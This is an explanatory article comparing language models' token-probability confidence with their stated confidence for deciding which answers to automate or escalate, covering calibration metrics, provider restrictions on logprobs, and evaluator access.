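# Token Probabilities or Stated Confidence: Which to Rely On for Oversight and Deployment Decisions

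## What the two kinds of confidence are and how decisions use them

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. There are two usual ways to get this number. Token confidence is a score that software calculates by combining the probabilities the model computes for each token, or piece of text, in its answer. Stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence", is a probability the model writes along with its answer when a prompt asks for one. The two numbers can differ widely for the same answer. Companies that run language models, and the people who oversee them, use such numbers to decide which answers to send out unchecked, which to send to a person, and which to block.

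### From next-token probabilities to one score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each probability is therefore conditional on all the text before it. Many commercial interfaces don't provide these values, and those that do report the logarithm of the probability, or logprob.

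Most answers run to several tokens, so someone has to choose how to combine them. Suppose a model answers a question about a prescription with "metoprolol", and the word splits into four pieces with probabilities 0.60, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. The product, 0.58, is the probability that the model writes exactly this string. Products shrink with length, though: forty tokens at 0.98 each multiply to 0.45, even if the model hardly wavered anywhere. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tries to predict whether generated code will work, gives this as its reason for using the geometric mean instead, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ probabilities:

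$$c_{\text{token}} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\Big)$$

For "metoprolol" that gives 0.87. This is somewhat too high, because the model chose between drugs only at the first piece. The spelling forces the other three, and their near-certain probabilities raise the score. One remedy is to use the lowest token probability, here 0.60. For tasks with a fixed list of labels, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) scores only the tokens where the labels allow more than one continuation.

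If the answer is a yes or no, or a letter from a multiple-choice list, the first token gives the whole answer and its probability can serve as the score, either raw or rescaled. Suppose the letter A gets 0.30, the other three letters share 0.20, and the remaining half goes to words such as "The" or "Let" that might begin a sentence. The raw score for A is 0.30. Rescaled so that the four letters sum to one, it is 0.60. Papers report both versions under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both for five small open-weight models on five benchmarks with five prompts each, and the calibration error (defined below) differed by 0.149 on average. In one extreme case it was 0.891 with the raw score and 0.066 with the rescaled one.

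### Asking for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) made stated confidence a serious alternative to token probabilities. It showed that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude typically stated probabilities closer to their real accuracy than their output probabilities were, often with half the calibration error. Token probabilities weren't available for most of these models, so the paper estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how often the most common one came up.

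Their basic prompt asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" in one reply. Many variants exist. The prompt can ask for the probability in a second turn, after the answer, or ask for several guesses with a probability for each, and the software keeps the top one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) asks for a probability for every possible answer, with the probabilities summing to one and a "None of the above" entry when there are too many answers to list. The model can also choose among phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

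Whatever the format, the software has to find the number in the reply, and some replies don't contain one. With one of the five prompt wordings that Karmakar and Chatterjee tried, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of replies on a sentiment benchmark. With other wordings, it mostly gave one.

### What each number is about

Token confidence applies to a particular wording of an answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower one. Both names mean the same country, but the model divides probability among all the strings it could write, and a rare spelling gets a small share. A low token score may therefore mean that the answer is doubtful, or only that it can be phrased in many ways. The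 models in that paper are old, but the same thing happens in any system that divides probability among strings.

The token score also depends on the context in which the answer appears. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open-weight models had given to four sets of questions and measured each answer's token score twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, although the answers, and therefore their correctness, were the same.

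A model generates its stated confidence as additional output, the same way it generates any other text. When it writes "Confidence: 80%", it generates the token "80" rather than alternatives such as "70" or "90". *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state confidence, works directly on the probabilities of these candidate numbers. The probability of the token "80" measures how likely the model was to write that number, not how likely its answer is to be right.

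A model's stated confidence appears to be more than its answer's token probabilities put into words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The researchers showed the model its own earlier answers to trivia questions and asked it to rate its confidence in each one. Six measures drawn from the answers' token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activations (the numbers it passes from layer to layer) at the position just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers transplanted activations from that position in a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

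They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a separate computation, before it is asked for a rating. This seems right, at least for short factual answers. The separate evaluation isn't necessarily better, though, since in the same experiments the token score distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly more often than the stated score did.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied two correct names for the same trivia answer, stated confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first alias listed.

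### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches accuracy: of the answers that get 80%, about 80% are right. The common measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

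AUROC measures how well the scores rank answers, which is a separate property from calibration. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them doesn't change it but may make the ECE much worse.

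Either property can be present without the other. Tian and colleagues point out that a system which guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The opposite fault is common in practice. Kim and Kang's token scores, taken from the prompt that produced the answers, had a fairly good average AUROC of 0.757 but a very poor ECE of 0.308, because the scores were higher than accuracy in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.425 to 0.202 when it stated a distribution instead of one probability, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.670.

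The two faults also differ in how easy they are to fix. Temperature scaling divides the logits behind a score by one constant, fitted on cases whose right answers are known. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) note in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that this can improve calibration but never changes the ranking. It can therefore easily fix an overconfident score that ranks well, if labelled cases are available, but it cannot fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

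### A thousand cases

Suppose a model decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 800 right. The operator sets a threshold. Claims that score at or above it go through automatically, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of claims that go through automatically, and risk is the error rate among them. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity each score takes only three values.

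| Signal | Score | Claims with this score | Wrong among them | Coverage with threshold here | Risk with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.99 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| Token | 0.95 | 300 | 60 | 80% | 8.75% |
| Token | 0.90 | 200 | 130 | 100% | 20% |
| Stated | 0.90 | 500 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Stated | 0.80 | 300 | 60 | 80% | 13.75% |
| Stated | 0.55 | 200 | 90 | 100% | 20% |

The stated score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. The token score has an ECE of 0.16, mostly because of the 200 claims scored at 0.90, only 35% of which are correct. But the token score has a higher AUROC, 0.87 compared with 0.70 for the stated score.

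An operator who takes both scores at face value and sets the threshold at 0.90 does much better with the stated score. With that score, 500 claims go through with 50 errors, which matches the 10% error rate that a score of 0.90 implies. With the token score, all 1,000 claims go through with 200 errors, and reviewers check none of them.

Now suppose the operator has first checked a sample of claims and knows the right-hand columns. If the risk may not exceed 10%, a token threshold of 0.95 automates 800 claims with 70 errors (8.75%) and leaves reviewers 200 claims, of which 130 need correcting. The stated score can automate only 500. If the limit is 5%, the token score can still automate half the claims, but the stated score can automate none, because even the claims with its highest value are wrong one time in ten. The signal labels are arbitrary here, and swapping them would not change the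 arithmetic. The outcome depends on whether the operator has labelled cases to choose the threshold with.

Three values also mean at most three useful thresholds, which is a real limitation of many stated scores.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the trade-off. An operator can cap the risk and look for the highest coverage, as above, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk, which suits an office with enough reviewers for exactly 200 claims a day. Either way, the risk in the table is an estimate from a finite sample, and a different sample of 500 could easily have had fifteen errors instead of ten. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) therefore looks for a rule that keeps the true risk under a target with a chosen level of certainty.

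### The decisions at stake

The simplest decision is whether to answer. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that lets the model either answer and give its confidence as a decimal, or reply "I don't know" and leave the confidence blank. In that setting, low coverage means users go without answers.

The insurance case is a decision about whether to automate or escalate. Sun and colleagues mention the same decision in medical triage and content moderation, and Wang and colleagues describe sending a case to a physician when confidence in a clinical diagnosis is low. In these settings, low coverage takes up more staff time.

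A newer use is with agents, models that take actions such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Each proposed action gets a score, and the threshold determines whether the system runs or blocks it. Plain risk fits this case badly because it counts every error equally, while ten wrong deletions may do far more harm than ten wrong refusals. The formal definition of risk allows a different weight for each error, but someone has to supply the weights.

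The last decision is whether to release a model for a given use. It depends on how the confidence score behaves over a whole test set, which can vary a good deal from one test to the next. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue for a "deployment-readiness profile" in place of a single accuracy figure. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam, all five of their main models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. On the easier benchmarks, the same models' stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as their token scores, and sometimes better.

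## Which models reveal token probabilities and why providers withhold them

An operator can set a threshold on token confidence only if the provider returns token probabilities, and providers no longer do so for most of the strongest closed models. Stated confidence is ordinary text, so it is available through every interface. A company that has committed to one of those closed models can therefore use only stated confidence, and may never have compared the two. The rules on access to probabilities differ by model and setting, and some have changed from one day to the next.

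### Access, provider by provider

OpenAI restricts access to token probabilities (logprobs) on its recent models. These models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers control its length with a parameter called reasoning effort. On some models the lowest setting is `none`, which switches reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 support logprobs only at `none`, and requesting them at any other setting raises an error. Requests for logprobs always fail on the original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions.

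The rule carries over to GPT-6. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs parameters from any request whose effort is not `none`. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer `none`, which implies that neither model gives customers token probabilities, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer `none`. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists the setting without mentioning logprobs, but GPT-5.6 probably follows the same rule, since the families before and after it do.

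Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains how to call the Claude models with software written for OpenAI's. It lists both logprobs parameters as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. These entries apply to a compatibility layer, not to Anthropic's own interface. But the page also points developers to features that only Anthropic's own interface has, such as prompt caching and summaries of Claude's thinking, and logprobs aren't among them.

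The best evidence for Google is a forum exchange. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither Vertex AI nor AI Studio, Google's two developer services, returned logprobs for those models, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply was "WAI" (working as intended), with the explanation that Google no longer returns logprobs for any 3.x model. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one matches what other users found.

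It is unclear whether DeepSeek's V4 models return logprobs while reasoning. DeepSeek used to warn developers that requesting logprobs from its earlier reasoning model would return an error. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, lists four parameters that have no effect during reasoning, and logprobs isn't one of them. Spring, a Java framework, has logprobs fields in its DeepSeek client, but they may not be filled in while the model reasons.

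This matters less for DeepSeek, because the company publishes its models' weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model computes every logit, though the server software may return only some of them. According to a reply in the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, TGI, a server program from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports the logprob of each token the model writes and, on request, those of some top alternatives, but doesn't normally return the full logits. An operator who wants the full logits can switch to other software without anyone's permission.

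| Models | Token probabilities for customers | As of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 | Follows from OpenAI's rule |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 2026 | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-5.6 | Probably only with reasoning off | July 2026 | Inferred; OpenAI's guide doesn't mention them |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | 2026 | OpenAI's guide |
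| Gemini 3.x | None | August 2026 | Forum reply to J_Kvt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions | August 2026 | J_Kvt's own test |
| Claude | None | November 2026 | Anthropic, for the compatibility layer |
| DeepSeek V4, through DeepSeek | Unclear while reasoning | August 2026 | DeepSeek's guide doesn't mention them |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | All | Any time | The operator computes them |

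### A signal that comes and goes

In July 2025 Google recommended using token probabilities to decide what to automate. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities (logprobs) on Vertex AI and showed developers how to accept a classification only above a threshold such as 90%, and how to send a case to a person when the two most likely labels are too close in probability. In its example, the model labels a lukewarm restaurant review "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of 0.979, while "Positive" gets 0.008 and "Negative" 0.004.

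About three months later, around 24 October, the feature stopped working on Google's other service for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that a request that had worked the day before now returned an error, and those who looked for an announcement didn't find one. Gemini 2.0 Flash still worked. One user got token probabilities again by switching to Vertex AI, and another, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, said access kept moving between the two services. Access had been limited earlier too, when a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily limit after three calls.

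In 2026 Google stopped returning logprobs through Vertex AI as well, at least for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* again learned of the change from an error message, and one said that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from 2.5 Flash in August, so either the change to 2.5 was partial or Google reversed it. This access may not last, because in April Google Cloud (2026) set 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for the 2.5 models. A developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions API has no logprobs fields.

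OpenAI's documented rule has changed less than the API's actual behavior. The developer who started the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned them for all nine tokens of a plain reply, but it returned an empty list with structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed format. GPT-4.1 didn't have the problem. Classification systems often use structured output because other software has to read the label, so a system that also uses logprobs to measure confidence needs the combination that failed.

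In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tested four models and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one and gave a server error when the user requested two. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned twenty, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These failures look like bugs that OpenAI may have fixed since, but they suggest that the feature gets little attention.

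The insurance operator from the earlier example automates 800 of 1,000 claims with a token threshold of 0.95. If logprobs disappeared with an error message, as they did at Google, claims would pile up until someone changed the code, but the operator could see the problem. Anthropic's compatibility layer silently ignores most fields it doesn't support, so the request would succeed without returning probabilities. The product of an empty list is 1 by mathematical convention, and standard programming libraries follow it. A program that multiplies token probabilities would therefore give every claim a confidence of 1 and let all 1,000 through, including the 200 wrong ones. A case with a missing score ought to go to a person, and someone has to write that rule before the scores go missing.

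Replacing logprobs with the stated score would also increase the number of claims sent to reviewers from 200 to 500 at the same 10% limit on risk. The operator could instead move to another model that still returns logprobs, but would need a fresh sample of labelled claims to set a new threshold, because a threshold fitted to one model's scores isn't valid for another's.

Open weights protect against most of this. In July 2026, Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* release notes (2026) that it would retire its hosted versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and other models on 21 October. Unlike a Gemini customer, a customer who had built on one of those three could run the same weights elsewhere and keep the threshold after checking that the scores still agree.

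### What partial access leaves out

Providers that return token probabilities return only a small part of what the model computed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its two main interfaces, lists a limit of the twenty most likely tokens at each position, sometimes fewer. This is usually enough for choosing between a few labels. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, every unlisted token has at most 0.001, so a missing label can't have been a serious candidate. If the listed labels have a combined probability of 0.50 and the top one has 0.30, five missing labels would lower the top label's rescaled score from 0.600 to 0.594 at most.

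The cutoff matters more when the list is shorter or missing. Some of the forum users got the probability of the written token but an empty list of alternatives. In the earlier example with the letter A, they would have only the raw score of 0.30 and could not calculate the rescaled 0.60. OpenAI has also used a placeholder logprob, −9999.0, for any written token outside the twenty most likely. A single placeholder reduces both the product and the geometric mean of a long answer's token probabilities to practically zero, so software has to catch it.

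OpenAI reports probabilities only for tokens the model writes in its reply, so a developer can't supply a finished answer and find out how likely the model was to write it. Kim and Kang needed to do this to score the same answer after two different prompts, and they used open-weight models, where it is straightforward.

Customers also cannot easily tell how faithful the reported values are. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claimed that OpenAI computes them in a separate step that hides information. This is speculation, but customers have no direct way to disprove it.

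With reasoning models the gap is of another kind. Customers pay for the chain of thought in tokens, but at OpenAI and Google they don't receive it in full, and no probabilities come with it. Suppose a model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ in response to a question $q$ and then gives an answer $a$. The probability that the model arrives at that answer is a sum over all the chains it might have written:

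$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

A token score taken from the visible answer measures only how probable that answer is given the one chain of reasoning the model happened to write. If the chain concludes that the answer is B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Suppose that seven out of ten chains end in B and three in C, and that the final letter has a probability of 0.99 each time. The token score is then 0.99 for either answer, although the model answers B only about 70% of the time. To estimate the 70%, an operator has to run the question many times, which is one of the substitutes that need no token probabilities.

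DeepSeek returns its chain of thought as text, and anyone who runs the open weights can also get the chain's token probabilities. These are of limited use, because multiplying them over a chain of 2,000 tokens gives a tiny number whether the reasoning is good or bad. Low probabilities at particular steps may be informative, but someone has to decide which steps matter.

OpenAI's rule therefore withholds less useful information about reasoned answers than it seems to, since a token's probability after hidden reasoning would often be near 1 anyway. But it does limit what an operator can score. At effort `none`, the token probability applies to an answer the model gave without reasoning, which may be different from and worse than the one it would give after reasoning. An operator could also ask GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning off, whether an answer from Astra is right, and read the probability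 of "yes". This would measure the confidence of Terra, the weaker model, in Astra's answer.

### Why providers hold them back

None of the companies gives a reason in the documents that set these limits, so most of the explanations in circulation are inferences. The best supported is that probabilities leak information about the model itself. A language model's last step turns an internal list of numbers, the hidden vector, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and it does so with a fixed table of weights:

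$$z = W h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector, $W$ the table and $z$ the logits. The vocabulary has many more tokens than $h$ has entries. In a toy model with five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, each of the five logits is a fixed mixture of the same two numbers, so the logits after any third prompt are a combination of those after the first two. Someone who collects the logits from enough prompts can work out that $h$ has two entries and recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates.

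*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how logprobs can expose part of a commercial model. OpenAI's interface showed only a few top logprobs, but it also let customers raise the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. By pushing one token after another into the visible list, the researchers could reconstruct the hidden logprobs. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models and confirmed that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reached similar results and estimated the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096.

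This is the one case in which the link between the risk and the interface is on record. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make the attack harder. But this doesn't show that the leak explains today's restrictions. The attack recovers only one layer of the model, and it is much cheaper when a customer can combine logprobs with logit bias than with either alone. Carlini and colleagues also found slower versions that need no logprobs. OpenAI still lists both parameters in its API reference and returns logprobs on models with reasoning off, so it evidently considers the remaining leak tolerable there.

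The other usual explanation is that providers want to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed why probabilities help with this. Besides the word that came next, the new model learns how likely each alternative was, so it needs fewer examples. That would make a model easier for competitors to copy. For a reasoning model, though, the valuable material is the chain of thought, and the probabilities of the final answer add little to it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the chain, along with user experience and the option of monitoring it. That explanation did not cover logprobs.

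Another reason for withholding token probabilities, perhaps as important, is that providers seem to treat token selection as internal and want to be free to change it without breaking customers' software. They have been withdrawing control over sampling at the same time, including control over temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more or less random but reveals very little about its weights. OpenAI accepts a custom temperature only with reasoning off, Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, Google Cloud ignores custom values on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and DeepSeek ignores them in thinking mode. Anthropic has a further motive, though it doesn't connect it with logprobs. It warns that text generated with non-default sampling settings may lack its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. Anyone who could see the true probabilities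 would presumably find such a pattern easier to detect and remove.

### Access for outside evaluators

Providers can give token probabilities to a few vetted evaluators and still protect their models from competitors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that auditors should see more than inputs and outputs. Tests that only send prompts and read replies can miss failures nobody thought to prompt for, and they give little evidence of why a failure occurred. Auditors with access to the internals can search for failures more efficiently and check whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is true. Token probabilities give auditors slightly more access than text alone, but much less than the weights would.

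Token probabilities would help most in measuring rare behaviour. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of approving a forbidden payment in some situation, an evaluator who can only sample replies needs around 100,000 runs to see it once. An evaluator with the full probabilities can read the figure from a single run, provided the model decides in its first few tokens. If the provider returns only the twenty most likely tokens, the forbidden option may not be among them.

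The main objection to deeper access is that it leaks secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that developers can let auditors run their analyses remotely without holding the weights, have them work on the company's premises, and bind them by contract. These safeguards seem sufficient for token probabilities, because the extraction attacks depend on an outsider freely sending very large numbers of queries, and a company can log and limit what a named evaluator sends.

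A better objection is that many evaluations don't need token probabilities. A team testing whether a model can break into a computer network needs long runs with good tools, and the probabilities of individual words add little. The objection is stronger for reasoning models, because they make the decision in the chain of thought. An evaluator who had the answer's probabilities without the chain would see only numbers close to 1. If evaluators can have only one of the two, the chain is more useful. But where an operator or provider uses a token score as a safeguard, outsiders can't test that safeguard without the scores.

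Rules and pledges have so far focused on things other than token probabilities. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI law, asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. It does not list token probabilities. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but lets the companies set the terms of access.

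In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Neither the pledges nor the accord seems to settle which model outputs an evaluator may read. An evaluator working inside a company could in principle get every logit, including those for the chain of thought,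 so their access depends more on the agreement that sets up their post than on any public interface. An evaluator who needs token probabilities would benefit from an agreement that explicitly includes them.

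## Why published comparisons do not agree on the better signal

Published research does not settle which signal an operator with access to both should use. Many studies have compared the two, and their conclusions conflict, sometimes for the same model. Much of the conflict comes from how each study measured its scores.

### Opposite results for the same models

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The prompt asked for the letter of the right option and a confidence from 0 to 100, and nothing else. The token score was the raw probability of the letter. It separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated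 confidence. In an earlier version of the paper, with seven models, the token score's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

The models' stated confidences were typically above 80 and in multiples of 5, whether the answers were right or wrong. This makes it hard to set a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best threshold on the stated score let through 90% of the right answers but also 72% of the wrong ones. The best threshold on the token score let through 66% of the right answers and less than 10% of the wrong ones. The researchers concluded that clinicians and patients shouldn't rely on the certainty a chatbot reports.

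Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on the ten-option exam MMLU-Pro and found that a third signal, hedged wording, had the best AUROC and ECE on average, by roughly 10% over the next-best score. Their prompt asked for a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording wherever the model was unsure. They scored each reply by the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply, the stated number, and a rating of the hedging. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated the hedging after reading the reply with the number removed.

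Seven models appear in both studies, though perhaps not in identical versions. Their AUROCs were:

| Model | Medical exam: token | Medical exam: stated | MMLU-Pro: token | MMLU-Pro: stated | MMLU-Pro: judged hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
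| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Stated confidence did about equally well in both studies, within 0.07 for every model, but the token score was 0.18 to 0.28 lower on MMLU-Pro. The disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from the token score, most likely because the two studies computed it over different text. On the medical exam, the score covered only the answer letter, which the model wrote before any reasoning, so it reflected any uncertainty between options. On MMLU-Pro, it covered the whole explanation, where the letter is one token among many and most of the others reflect choices of phrasing.

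The medical study contains some evidence for this. When Bentegeac and colleagues replaced the letter's probability with a score over the whole reply, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.77, even though the reply followed a fixed template. But the exams also differ in difficulty and in the number of options, and we can't separate these causes using the published figures.

Scoring only the answer letter wouldn't necessarily have helped on MMLU-Pro, because a letter that follows an explanation tends to have a probability near 1. On mathematical reasoning, *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that single token probabilities can be saturated and poorly calibrated, and that patterns across the whole chain of reasoning are more reliable. This finding and the seemingly opposite medical result can both be right, because the answer token reflects the model's uncertainty when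 it answers immediately, but more of that uncertainty appears in the reasoning when it reasons first.

The result favoring judged hedging also deserves less weight. Tao and colleagues noticed that the judge gave low ratings to replies that ignored the instructions, and many of these replies were wrong. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that got 25% of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.76 for judged hedging, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.75. Its AUROC for stated confidence was 0.53, close to chance. The average over 80 models includes many such small models. For some of the strongest models, stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than judged hedging did (0.79 compared with 0.77 for Grok 3). With reasoning switched on, the token score ranked answers best in five of the eight Qwen3 models. The results include no token score for eleven models, including all those from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

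### Different metrics and different definitions

Even within one study, the better signal can depend on the metric. Tao and colleagues compared three confidence scores, and for all five OpenAI models that returned token probabilities, the token score had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For GPT-4.1, the token score had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.684, while the stated score had 0.176 and 0.748. For that model, the stated score is the better choice if the operator can recalibrate it on labelled cases, and otherwise the token score is.

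Two ranking metrics can also disagree about which signal is better. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on four datasets. Its reported gains for a hybrid method imply that stated confidence was 3.8 percentage points ahead of token confidence on AUROC but 1.0 point behind on the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are rejected. This area depends heavily on the order of the most confident answers, because they are rejected last and so affect most of the curve. It is closer than AUROC to what an operator with a threshold cares about.

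Papers also use the same name for different quantities, so two results for "logit-based confidence" may come from different methods. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the term means the probability the model gives to the word "True" when a separate prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), logit-based confidence is calculated from the model's probabilities over the candidate answers. This second measure was consistently better calibrated than stated confidence in preliminary experiments.

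Published comparisons also differ in how they treat replies without a readable confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* leaves them out, and Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of replies on average because a program couldn't extract an answer or a score. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* counts such a reply as a wrong answer with maximum confidence. For the prompt that got almost no readable numbers out of Mistral-7B, this rule would give stated confidence an ECE of almost 1, while leaving out the unreadable replies would base the ECE on the few that happened to contain a number. Counting unreadable replies as wrong seems better for an operator, who has to do something with every reply, though sending them to a person is more sensible than treating them as certain.

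Both signals may be poor on long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) covers 685,000 long-form answers that up to 20 models gave to science questions. Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence was well calibrated, but agreement among repeated answers to the same question was well calibrated.

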